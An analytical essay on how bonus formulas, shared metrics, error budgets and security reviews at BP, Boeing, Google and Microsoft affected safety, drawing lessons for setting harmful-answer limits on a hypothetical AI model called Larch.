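At BP's Texas City refinery, half of the bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety metric in the formula was the recordable injury rate, which counts injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers but leaves out deaths. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, the same year its managers reported a "best ever" injury rate and BP raised the site's bonuses.

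The head of the Texas City refinery commissioned a frank survey of its safety culture and argued against budget cuts. A business plan dated March 15, 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Yet two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that their safety efforts had persuaded an executive to improve everyone's payouts. The executives had considered stepping in at the refinery but decided not to because the injury rate was improving.

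The refinery also had a process safety group, made up of a manager and four coordinators. It tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests, and how many of the site's promised safety repairs and changes were finished on time. None of these metrics counted towards the bonus at the time of the explosion, but on-time completion had counted until 2003. Texas City completed 95% of its promised safety actions on time in 2002. In 2004, it completed 79%, against a target of 90%. The process safety manager linked the decline to BP's removal of the metric from the bonus formula.

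This evidence covers only one site before and after one change, and the refinery had other problems in those years, including cost pressure and a rapid turnover of leaders. The 95% may also be overstated, because the CSB found a habit of ticking boxes without doing the work, and someone who wants a bonus can declare a repair finished when it isn't. Even so, people at Texas City seem to have attended to what counted towards their pay. Consultants who surveyed the workforce heard that managers looked after personal safety more closely because it counted for or against them "on their current watch".

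The usual lesson from Texas City is that injury bonuses are dangerous, and the injury rate did mislead BP's executives. The refinery also shows what can happen when a small safety team alone owns the important metrics. Production staff shared responsibility for the injury rate, which improved, while the process safety metrics tracked by five specialists got worse. A reader could fairly take this as an argument for tying the pay of the people who ran the plant to process safety.

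BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and found that the company had "mistakenly interpreted" falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funds from safety projects, whereas the CSB described budget cuts and production pressure as major factors.

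The panel's recommendations gave two of the four jobs of ownership to different people. BP would hold executives and refinery managers accountable for process safety at every level, so they would bear the consequences. The board would hire an independent monitor, with no stake in the managers' bonuses, to check the results and report on the company's progress every year for at least five years. A safety KPI for Larch's capability lead, based on tests run by outsiders, would have roughly the same structure.

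### Frequent injuries and rare explosions

Injury rates are attractive as a safety measure because injuries are common enough for a change in the count to be informative. If a plant has 100 injuries one year and 60 the next, luck is an unlikely explanation. Explosions are too rare to compare this way. Suppose a well-maintained refinery has a 1 in 30 chance of a major explosion each year, and neglect raises this to 1 in 10.

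| Years of operation | Chance of no explosion at the well-maintained refinery | Chance of no explosion at the neglected refinery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 10 | 71% | 35% |

A year without an explosion is therefore almost no evidence that the plant is safe. Even after ten such years, someone who began by thinking good and bad maintenance equally likely would put the odds of good maintenance at only about two to one, and most of the managers would have left by then.

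This also makes it hard to prevent neglect by punishing people after a disaster. Suppose a manager can earn an extra $50,000 a year by postponing maintenance, and this raises the risk of an explosion from 1 in 30 to 1 in 10. The added risk is 1 in 15, so the penalty for an explosion would have to be at least $750,000 to deter the manager. If the neglected equipment won't fail until after the manager has left for another job, the penalty will work only if it still applies to them.

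Counting small injuries doesn't solve the problem, because they have different causes from major accidents. A rule about handrails prevents falls but doesn't fix a corroded pipe. BP had a programme in which employees watched each other work and noted unsafe behaviour. It produced 48,000 observations in 2004, but these did not normally cover process safety. So rewarding people for reporting hazards isn't enough either if they aren't looking for the ones that cause major accidents.

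A better metric counts fairly common events that have the same causes as the catastrophe. BP had data on such events at Texas City. Leaks and other escapes of material there rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Chance alone would usually change a count of that size by only about 20, so the rise was a clear warning unless staff had become better at reporting leaks. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of restarts. Operators did not report this, and managers did not review the computer records that showed it.

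Leading indicators, such as inspections finished by their due date, show whether protective work has happened. Lagging indicators, such as leaks and near misses, show that something has already gone wrong. The Baker panel recommended using both. Either type can become unreliable once pay depends on it, since staff can leave a leak out of the log as easily as a sprained wrist. Both are better targets than the injury rate, but someone other than those staff still needs to check them.

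An outside inspector is little help if they rely on the same misleading number as the company. BP relied on injury rates, and EHS Today's *CSB* reports that the investigators also criticised OSHA for concentrating its inspections on sites with many injuries, which took its attention away from other dangers.

Larch's harmful-answer rate has the same weakness. Most of the 1,000 test requests might concern fairly ordinary misuse, such as scams and harassment, and a company can measure progress on those. But suppose Larch gives useful help with a biological weapon in 1 of every 100,000 relevant requests. A test with 1,000 such requests would have a 99% chance of finding nothing. The company would need about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. If it combined everything into a single rate, a team could meet the 2% target by reducing Larch's help with scams, without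 reducing its help with biological weapons, the danger that matters most.

### Boeing's new formula

After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, Boeing gave safety and quality more weight in its bonus formula. This was a shared metric on a much larger scale than anything at Texas City, because bonuses depended on the same results for the staff who design and build the aircraft as for those who check them.

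Boeing soon changed the scheme again. Since the 2025 plan, a single "One Company Score" has determined payouts for its top executives and a large part of its workforce, according to its *2026 Investor Update* (2026). Boeing says it wants the whole company to work towards the same operational priorities.

With a single score, a division cannot improve its results by passing a problem to another, and people have more reason to help outside their own unit. But a single score also gives each person little influence over the result, as the district-wide targets did in the British job centres. The bonus of a manager on Boeing's 737 line now depends partly on people who build satellites. The weight of safety and quality within the score also matters. At Texas City, a 10% share for safety could never outweigh a 50% share for costs, and Boeing could have the same problem without a separate gate.

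The update also states that 93% of the chief executive's target pay for 2025 was variable. That is a strong incentive, but variable pay can depend on profits or the share price as easily as on safety.

Production has recovered since the change. Boeing (2026) reported 600 commercial deliveries in 2025, the most in any year since 2018. This is evidence against the objection that paying for safety and quality would stop the company from delivering aircraft. It doesn't show that the aircraft are safer, because delivery counts include defective aircraft, such as the 737 MAX 9 that lost its panel.

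Crediting the bonus with the recovery would be just as hard. A strike had stopped much of Boeing's production in the autumn of 2024, so some improvement was likely anyway. The Federal Aviation Administration limited production of the 737 MAX after the accident, which put direct pressure on Boeing to fix its quality problems. In December 2025, Boeing also bought Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that makes the 737's fuselage. Each of these could have affected production or quality regardless of the bonus formula.

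Defect counts are more relevant to safety than delivery counts, but they can mislead in the same way as injury counts. If Boeing's inspectors record fewer faults in 2026 than in 2023, the work may have improved, or they may have become more reluctant to record faults. A rise could also be a good sign, if employees who once kept quiet have started to speak up. Airlines have no share in Boeing's bonus, so their figures on faults found after delivery would be more trustworthy.

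It will take many years of accident records to show whether the new formula reduces the risk of serious accidents. Suppose manufacturing faults cause one every five years on average. The chance of going two years without one is then about 67%. If the new formula cut the risk in half, the chance would rise to 82%, so two years without a serious accident would be likely either way.

Boeing could have learned more by introducing the formula at half of its factories first, as the German bakery chain did with its shops, and sending outside inspectors to count defects at every factory.

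## What has software engineering learned from sharing reliability and security metrics?

Boeing may wait many years to learn whether its bonus formula prevents accidents. A large website has small failures every day, so its operators can learn much sooner whether a rule about failures works. Google has such a rule for a conflict much like the one over Larch, between a team that wants to release and a team that wants fewer failures. Software companies have also tried to make developers responsible for security, though security metrics are harder to trust than reliability metrics.

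### Google's error budgets

Many Google services have a team of product developers, who write new features, and a team of site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep the service running. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, says the company judges developers largely on how fast they release new code, and SREs on how reliable the service is. But new code often breaks things. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. SREs therefore have a reason to resist the releases that developers need for a good review.

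Developers know how long a feature takes to write, and SREs know how close the service is to failing, but neither team knows both. Such teams usually reach an informal compromise over how much to test and how often to release, though the result may only reflect which team negotiates better. Google's *Introduction* to the subject warns that the split can eventually destroy trust and respect between the two groups.

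An error budget replaces the haggling with a number that both teams accept in advance. Product managers choose a target for the service, called a service level objective (SLO), such as working 99.9% of the time. The error budget is the amount of failure this target allows, which is 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. While some of the budget is left, developers can keep releasing. Once it runs out, releases stop and engineers work on reliability. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because its services run in many places and are rarely down everywhere at once. With a million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target allows 1,000 failures.

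Google sets reliability targets below 100%. Someone whose smartphone works 99% of the time can't tell a service that works 99.99% of the time from one that works 99.999% of the time. In one of Google's examples, a service with $1 million in revenue would gain $900 by improving from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900. Google also doesn't want teams to beat their targets by much, since they could have released more features and still met the target.

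When the error budget is nearly used up, developers themselves should ask for more testing, because another failure would delay their next launch. Google calls such a team "self-policing", but adds that this depends on the site reliability engineers (SREs) having the authority to stop a launch.

An automatic monitoring system does the measuring, one of the four jobs that make up ownership. Most release decisions follow from the rule, and the developers bear a consequence they care about, even if nobody's bonus depends on uptime. An error budget therefore limits the capability side's releases and is not a shared KPI, although Google says it gives both teams "a common incentive".

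A network failure can also use up the error budget, and the developers then have to slow their releases like everyone else, even though they didn't cause it. The rule applies automatically, as with an automatic bonus cut, so nobody has to decide who was at fault.

### When the budget runs out

Under Thurgood's policy, written for an example online game, the team stops all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs if the game has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a postmortem, which is an analysis of what went wrong, and include at least one top-priority repair. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or mistake caused the game to exceed the budget. If a company-wide network problem was the cause, the team may keep building features but can't release them until the freeze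 ends. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the budget calculation.

The choice of period strongly affects how long releases are frozen and when developers take risks. A 99.9% target allows about 40 minutes of failure in any four weeks, so after a one-hour outage the team can't release anything until the outage is more than four weeks old. If the budget instead reset every quarter, exceeding it in the first week would freeze releases for almost three months, while exceeding it by the same amount in the last week would freeze them for only a few days. Developers with plenty of budget left at the end of a quarter would also have a reason to rush out a risky release before the reset.

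The policy also leaves room for argument. It has rules for errors the team has miscategorized, so a developer who wants to ship has a reason to claim that a failure affected no users. Google also lets a team loosen its target if it's having trouble launching features. Moving from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the allowed downtime to 86.4 minutes a month. That may be sensible for a game, but the makers of Larch could use the same reasoning to raise their limit on harmful answers from 2% to 4%.

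Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a last resort and suggests that teams first agree to spend more time on reliability and less on features.

Nearly all the evidence that error budgets work comes from companies that use them. A guide from Google includes case studies of Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, and Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, but these too describe how companies adopted the practice. There seems to be no independent comparison, like the German bakery chain's experiment with its shops, of similar services with and without an error budget.

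The reports of failure are weaker still. youngju.dev's *SLO and Error Budget Execution Manual* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, says that in most organisations the target ends up on a dashboard and has no influence on releases. tianpan.co's *Error Budgets Sound Great in Theory* describes a "massive gap" between Google's book and every other company its author has seen. These are personal impressions, but we would expect the same wherever nobody has the authority to stop a launch. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* argues that a company can use error budgets without a separate reliability team as long as the product team has the discipline to stop by itself, which seems hard to expect three weeks before a launch.

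### Why a limit is stricter than a weighted score

Suppose the makers of Larch are choosing between three versions of the model, which they rank by a single score. Capability counts for 80% of the score and safety for 20%, with safety measured as the percentage of harmful requests that the model doesn't answer.

| Version of Larch | Capability score | Harmful answers | Combined score | Under a 2% limit |
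|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 71 | 4% | 76.0 | Can't ship |
| After the careful fix | 71 | 1.5% | 76.5 | Can ship |
| More capable, less safe | 74 | 10% | 77.2 | Can't ship |

The third version has the highest combined score, although it answers harmful requests almost seven times as often as the second. One extra point of capability adds 0.8 to the score, while one extra percentage point of harmful answers subtracts only 0.2, so a team can offset four more percentage points of harmful answers with one more point of capability. Under the limit, the third version is unacceptable however capable it is.

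Giving safety more weight raises the capability gain needed for this trade to succeed, but doesn't rule it out. With equal weights, the careful fix scores 84.75 and the third version 82. But if the third version's capability score rose from 74 to 80, it would score 85 and beat the careful fix again.

The nominal weight can also overstate how much safety affects the combined score. If realistic versions of Larch score anywhere from 60 to 80 on capability and give harmful answers to between 0% and 10% of harmful requests, capability can change the combined score by 16 points and safety by only 2. A company that says it gives safety a 20% weight may in practice be choosing its models almost entirely on capability.

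A limit has a different weakness, in that a team gains nothing by improving further once it meets the limit. Google accepts this for uptime because users barely notice further improvement. But reducing harmful answers is still worthwhile at a rate of 1.9%, so an AI company could use the limit to exclude unsafe versions and then a weighted score to choose among the rest.

### What security metrics reward

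An error budget needs a count that people trust. Security teams count vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use, but the count depends heavily on how hard people have looked for them. In October 2026, Google patched 25 flaws in Android, its phone operating system (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In November it patched 216, including 23 critical ones (The Hacker News, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*, 2026). A jump like this could come from a more thorough search or from the timing of the repairs, and it surely doesn't mean that Android became nine times more dangerous in a month.

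Suppose two teams each start with 100 flaws in their software, and only one team looks hard for them.

| | Team that looks hard | Team that barely looks |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 60 | 10 |
| Flaws fixed | 50 | 10 |
| Share of known flaws fixed | 83% | 100% |
| Known flaws still open | 10 | 0 |
| All flaws remaining | 50 | 90 |

The second team looks better because it has fixed a larger share of its known flaws and has none left open. The first team's software is far safer, but in practice nobody can observe the numbers in the last row. A target for fewer known flaws would punish the first team for looking for them, while a reward for each flaw found could encourage people to report trivial ones.

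Severity scores are supposed to separate serious flaws from trivial ones. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. But attackers may never exploit a severe flaw. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* (2018) compared the scores of 94,597 known flaws with evidence of whether attackers exploited them. Fixing every flaw with a score of 7 or more would have covered 53% of the exploited flaws, and only about 31% of the flaws fixed would have been exploited ones.

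If 1,000 flaws mattered, a company following the rule would make about 1,710 repairs and still miss 470 of them. Cyentia's prediction model would have caught 620 of the 1,000 with about 1,020 repairs. Cyentia produced the study with Kenna Security, which sells software for ranking flaws by risk, so both had an interest in showing that the free, standard scores fall short.

Managers also like to measure how long flaws take to fix, because they can compare that time with a deadline. But the average can rise when a team does the right thing. A team might have nine easy flaws that each take two days to fix and one dangerous flaw that takes 200 days. Its average repair time is two days if it never fixes the dangerous flaw, and almost 22 days if it fixes all ten.

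One remedy is to also count how long unrepaired flaws have been open. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 4*, a report from around 2020, does this with survival analysis, which follows every flaw until somebody fixes it. Across roughly 100 firms, half of the flaws were still open after 159 days. The report also warns that closing every flaw as fast as possible would be wasteful. Firms that fixed flaws quickly tended to devote a smaller share of their repairs to the ones that mattered.

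### When developers are supposed to own security

Managers often want developers to "own" security, but the word is ambiguous. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) found 28 definitions of ownership in software research. Field studies show more clearly what happens when a company asks developers to take on security work.

Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017), in *Can security become a routine?*, followed a group of developers after outside consultants had tested their product, reported its vulnerabilities and given them security training. The developers came to understand security better but didn't change how they worked. They fixed the flaws during their existing stabilisation phase and kept designing features as before. They admitted that something needed to change, but defended the structure that was preventing it.

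Something similar could easily happen with Larch. The safety team might report the 4%, and the capability team might train the model to refuse more in the last few weeks. Both teams would learn something about safety, but they would start work on the next model with the same data and habits, without changing the decisions that caused the problem.

An earlier report by the same researchers, *First-time security audits as a turning point?* (2016), partly attributed the lack of lasting change at a major software vendor to having nobody dedicated to security. Türpe and Poller (2017) add an explanation based on Scrum, a common way of organising software projects. Scrum teams are good at meeting explicit requirements that bring business value, but customers often just assume that software will be secure. A safety KPI would at least make the requirement explicit, which is a point in its favour.

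But security flaws don't always come from a lack of knowledge. For *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model*, Palombo, Tabari and colleagues (2020) placed two doctoral students inside a software company for a total of 18 months. The students joined in the coding and meetings, attacked the company's software to find flaws, and watched how people reacted. The researchers found that developers sometimes introduced or overlooked flaws on purpose because it was hard to manage the various parties' responsibilities.

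An earlier poster from the project, *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company* (2019), lists some of the justifications the researchers heard, including that attackers were unlikely to discover bugs that had been there for years, and that fixing everything would cost too much and the company should focus on innovation. Management often valued productivity over the ability to write secure software. The researchers suggested that developers needed stronger incentives, which Microsoft has since tried with its whole workforce.

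Product managers may affect software security more than developers do. *Incorporating software security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2022) argues that a major cause of insecure software is the low priority and limited resources that product managers give to security. But managers do seem to think about it. In *It's not my responsibility to write them* (2025), 50 people in product management roles wrote requirements in an online exercise, and 90% included something about security. Writing such a requirement in an hour-long exercise is easier than delaying a real launch to meet it, so the main problem may be that managers don't commit enough time and resources to security, rather than that they don't ask for it.

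Embedding security experts among developers may improve security practices. The US National Science Foundation's record for *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* also summarizes a related study, in which another doctoral student worked as a software engineer at a company for eight months. Security practices improved during that time. According to the study, this was because colleagues with security expertise worked with the other developers on the company's actual products instead of teaching security in general. This gives some support to putting safety engineers in Larch's post-training group, but the study covered only one company, had no comparison group, and relied on an observer who was also a member of the team.

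These cases are small, but wider research has found the same problem. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies based on evidence from practitioners. It found that uncertainty about who is responsible for security decisions and work was among the most persistent problems, along with a shortage of time and expertise. Telling two teams that they both own a security metric would not reduce that uncertainty unless the company also decided who does each job.

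### Should different teams find and fix flaws?

Cyentia's Volume 4, one of the few sources with data on this, combined a survey of 103 organisations with records of how they had dealt with security flaws. Organisations where one team found flaws and another fixed them were faster at fixing them, could handle more of them, and did better overall.

This fits the argument for keeping measurement apart from repair, but it is limited evidence. Kenna commissioned the report, and its products help separate teams work together. All 103 organisations were Kenna customers, and only about 35% of the customers it approached took part. The result is also a correlation, as the report stresses. Separate teams may be more common in organisations with bigger security budgets, and the report found that adequate budgets went with faster repairs too. The report also compares who does the work, so it doesn't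 show whether the two teams should be judged on the same number.

Separating the teams can also cause problems. TechInformed describes a 2026 survey of 300 American security and IT professionals by another vendor, Seemplicity. Half of the security professionals spent at least as much time coordinating people, assigning repair requests and tracking deadlines as analysing risks. Seemplicity blames ownership problems for slowing down repairs, though it has an obvious reason to emphasise this because it sells ways to coordinate them. Still, a team that finds problems could plausibly produce more reports than the team that fixes them has time to read. An AI safety team could have the same problem if it has no claim on the capability team's time.

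### How Android reduced its memory flaws

Many of Android's worst vulnerabilities used to be memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The older languages C and C++ largely rely on programmers to avoid these mistakes. Newer code in Rust is much safer because the language rules out most of them.

Memory safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of Android's total over six years, according to ThreatDown. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) still cites Google's figure.

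The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, so the drop in their share doesn't just reflect people finding more flaws of other kinds. ThreatDown reports 223 for 2019 and 85 for 2022, and The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 by 2024.

Vander Stoep credits the choice of languages, and his account doesn't mention quotas for individual teams. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw, before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One flaw is very little to base a rate on, but even with five more undiscovered flaws, the rate would be 1.2 per million, still more than 800 times lower than in the C and C++ code.

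Developers also worked faster in Rust. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison used changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers, though developers may have picked easier jobs for Rust. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, k was negative, because making the code safer also made the other work easier. A company in that position has much less need for a bonus to protect safety from the pressure to ship.

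But Rust can't explain the whole decline. Google announced support for Rust in Android in 2021, and its developers wrote little Rust before 2023. Yet the number of memory-safety flaws had fallen by more than 60% by 2022. Other memory-safe languages and protections probably contributed. Google, which chose the strategy, is the source of all these figures.

A yearly quota might not have produced the same result. Developers had to learn a new language, and the amount of new Rust code took several years to catch up with C++. A team that had to lower its count of flaws by the end of the year would have done better to repair a few more old ones. An AI company might likewise gain more from a training method that reduces both harmful answers and needless refusals than from a quota for either, but researchers would need to be given time to develop it.

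### Failures that don't fit in a budget

Google's own account treats some failures as more serious than others. Google says engineers should quickly fix a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures, but that it would be appropriate to take the whole service down if the app showed one user's private contacts to another. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls 100% the wrong reliability target for almost everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

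Error budgets don't suit help with biological weapons, just as they don't suit pacemakers. If a million people asked Larch for such help, even a 99.999% success rate at refusing would let ten of them through. An error budget works because a company can overspend it and then recover. Pausing releases for a month protects a website's users from the next outage, but it can't undo an attack. It would also be absurd for a team to launch faster because Larch had given such help less often than the budget allowed.

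An outage is also much easier to notice than a harmful answer. A failed web request usually leaves an error in the logs, while a harmful answer may look like any other successful request. Larch could have exceeded its budget for months before anyone noticed.

A company can still set an error budget for its safeguards against a catastrophe. Suppose a filter checks Larch's answers for help with biological weapons and runs 99.9% of the time. If Larch keeps answering when the filter is down, users can get unfiltered answers for about 43 minutes a month. If Larch stops answering instead, that time becomes an ordinary outage, and the capability team has a strong reason to help keep the filter running. Any dangerous requests the filter misses while it's running would still get through, so the company would also need a release gate based on how well the filter works.

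## Did judging every employee on security make Microsoft safer?

In August 2024, after foreign spies had twice broken into its systems, Microsoft began including security in its employees' performance reviews. The rule covers the people who build and sell its products as well as its security specialists, so it is probably the largest case of product staff sharing responsibility for protecting customers. Microsoft has since added many protections, but it is less clear that the reviews led to them.

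### A key that should have expired

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they did it. The Board was a US panel of officials and outside experts that investigated serious cyberattacks.

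The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's servers use to confirm that someone has logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw let the hackers use it to get into business and government accounts too. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

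Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand. It stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage, before finishing the automatic system that was supposed to take over. This looks like the multitask problem, because people notice an outage within minutes, while an old key does no visible harm until somebody steals it.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's staff had written an alert that relied on a log Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service.

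The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate". Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The Board also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate account of the theft uncorrected for six months. In January 2024, during the review, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian group had got into its corporate email. The group also reached some of its source code.

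### Why fixing flaws didn't pay

A 2024 ProPublica investigation suggests that incentives were part of the problem. Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, had found that a flaw in a login product let intruders pose as legitimate users. He said he pressed the company for several years to deal with it. As a stopgap, he wanted customers to switch off a popular feature that let them log in once for everything. By his account, a product manager replied that this could alienate the federal government and cost Microsoft a huge contract. Harris left in August 2020. Within months it emerged that Russian hackers had used the flaw to take data from federal agencies.

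A team at Microsoft received hundreds or even thousands of reports of flaws a month and decided which ones needed fixing. But it relied on product managers to make the repairs, and their pay depended on releasing new features. Nate Warfield, who worked on the team, said people won promotion for "the next new shiny thing in Azure", Microsoft's cloud service, and not for fixing security bugs. A safety team that alone owned Larch's 4% would be in much the same position.

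These are the recollections of former employees, and Harris now works for a competitor. Microsoft told ProPublica that several reviews had supported its assessment of the flaw, but it didn't dispute the findings.

Microsoft had tried to solve the problem before, in 2002, when Bill Gates told all staff to choose security over new features. Former employees said that product teams became more responsive at first, but the effect wore off. This is a reasonable argument for changing employees' incentives as well as telling them what matters.

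### A security line in every review

Microsoft's first changes were to its engineering, not to pay. In November 2023, it announced the Secure Future Initiative, under which it planned to store signing keys in protected hardware, replace them automatically, and halve the time it took to deal with flaws in its cloud services.

In May 2024, after the Board's report, Microsoft's *Security above all else* announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. The company would write security standards for six areas, such as login systems and networks, and track how well teams followed them. Most goals were absolute, such as protecting 100% of user accounts with a login method that resists phishing. New deputy security officers would work with the engineering teams. Senior leaders would review progress every week, and the board of directors every quarter.

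In August, Kathleen Hogan, Microsoft's head of human resources, introduced the Security Core Priority in a memo that GeekWire published. Employees set the priority themselves in the online tool for performance reviews. One part is the same for everyone, and in an optional part they can describe what they will do in their own job. They discuss their progress with their manager, usually two or three times a year.

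| Who answers for security | What counts | Who judges it | Pay at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Security leadership and progress | Independent directors | 10% of target cash bonus |
| Other top executives | Security, among other operational results | Directors on the pay committee | Part of the half of the bonus that depends on operational results |
| Everyone else | Their own security contribution | Their manager | Not disclosed |

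Only the executives' part of this comes close to shared ownership in the strict sense, because their bonuses depend partly on the company's progress on security. Other employees are judged on their own security work, not on a shared metric. This avoids some of the free-riding that a company-wide score encourages, but an employee can still get a good review in a year when Microsoft has a serious breach, such as the one that let hackers read the commerce secretary's email.

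Under this design, Microsoft largely measures its own progress on security. The deputy security officers and engineering teams jointly report that progress to senior leaders, whose pay depends on it. Microsoft's announcement included no independent monitor like the one the Baker panel wanted for BP.

The policy also set no security requirements that products had to meet before release. The Cyber Safety Review Board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority than security work until it had made substantial improvements. Chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to "Do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority, but each team still had to decide when there was a conflict. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* contrasts this with 2002, when Microsoft had to halt development of its core software.

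### How much money depends on it

Microsoft's proxy statement, which discloses executive pay to shareholders, lists Nadella's target cash bonus for the year to June 2025 as $7.5 million. A formula based on revenue and profit determined 70% of it. The directors used their judgement for the other 30%, which was split equally between security, culture, and products and customers. Security had not been a separate category before.

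The security category was therefore worth $750,000 at target and could pay anything from nothing to $1.5 million, depending on the score. The directors gave Nadella 140%, the lowest of his three scores, which paid $1.05 million. If they had given him zero, he would still have received a cash bonus of about $8.5 million, 13% above target.

Nadella's total pay that year was $96.5 million, according to Windows Central, so the security award came to about 1% of it. Most of the rest was stock. The stock award depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business and on how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies, but not on security. Growth in Xbox revenue determined 15% of a $50 million target, or $7.5 million, which was ten times the amount tied to security.

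A year earlier, before the category existed, Nadella had asked for a smaller cash bonus and received $5.2 million, according to *Satya Nadella’s wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise*. That was $2.3 million below target. Under the new formula, a zero for security would have cut his target bonus by about a third of that amount. For the year to June 2026, his total pay fell to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that weaker Xbox revenue helped lower his cash bonus.

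A small sum can still matter to a wealthy executive, because the company publishes the score and shareholders can ask about it. But the directors' reasons for the 140% were mostly about effort. They mentioned the number of engineers Nadella had assigned to security, a new programme for European governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. They also credited him with measurable progress in all six areas, but did not cite a fall in successful attacks.

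### What the progress reports count

Microsoft published progress reports in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Some of their figures measure activity, such as training, and others measure controls, meaning protections that should make an attack harder. Very few come close to measuring an outcome, such as fewer intrusions or less stolen data. The table compares Microsoft's summary of the April 2025 report, *Securing our future* (2025), with two Microsoft summaries of the July 2026 report, *Securing our future* (2026) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

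| Type of result | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: staff who completed required training | 99% | More than 99% |
| Control: login that resists phishing | 92% of employee productivity accounts | 99.97% of pairs of users and devices |
| Control: new ways to detect attackers | More than 200 | More than 350 in total |
| Repairs | 73% of cloud flaws dealt with inside a shortened deadline | More than 550,000 serious flaws fixed in open-source software |
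| Company's own goals | 5 of 28 nearly complete, 11 with significant progress | 3 at target, 3 nearly complete, 12 with significant progress |

The activity figures are weak evidence of better security, since the developers in Poller's study kept their old habits after training. The April report also mentions the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That shows Microsoft was serious, but it doesn't show that the work made Microsoft safer.

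The controls are better evidence, particularly those that would have stopped the 2023 attack. By September 2024 Microsoft had moved its signing keys into protected hardware and begun replacing them automatically, which should give a thief much less time to use a stolen key. The Board had found that the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. However, Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* listed the protection of signing keys among the areas still in progress in April 2025.

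Other comparisons are difficult because Microsoft changed what it counted. It first counted employee accounts and later counted pairs of users and devices, so the rise from 92% to 99.97% may not measure progress on one thing. The 73% figure covers more products than the programme did at first and includes less serious flaws, so it can't be used to tell whether Microsoft met its aim of halving repair times. If there were still 28 goals in July 2026, Microsoft had yet to make significant progress on ten of them more than two years after setting them.

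The April report's closest measure of an outcome is the $4 billion in fraud attempts that Microsoft stopped, but that number also rises when criminals attempt more fraud. Neither summary gives the number of intrusions or of customers who lost data.

### Why the reviews may deserve little credit

Microsoft did much of the work too early for the reviews to have caused it. It planned the automatic replacement of keys in November 2023, nine months before it introduced the Security Core Priority. By May 2024 it had removed 730,000 outdated or substandard apps, about half the number of unused apps it reported removing by July 2026. It had closed about 5.75 million tenants (separate areas of its cloud) by September 2024, and closed only 550,000 more in the next seven months. Few employees could have had a review under the new rule by then.

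This evidence is limited because a company usually removes the easiest things first, so progress would have slowed anyway, and the reviews may have helped with the harder work that came later. Senior leaders also knew from May 2024 that their pay would depend on security. Still, two embarrassing intrusions, a highly critical government report and the reassignment of thousands of engineers could explain most of the early progress without the change to employee reviews.

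Reviews might also help in a way that progress reports wouldn't show. An engineer who wants to spend six weeks removing an old login method now has a reason their manager has to take seriously. Before 2024, according to the former staff who spoke to ProPublica, that engineer might have been better off building a new feature.

### Attacks after the change

In July 2025, hackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had released patches earlier that month, but they didn't fully fix the flaws, and the company had to issue emergency updates. It attributed some of the attacks to groups backed by the Chinese state.

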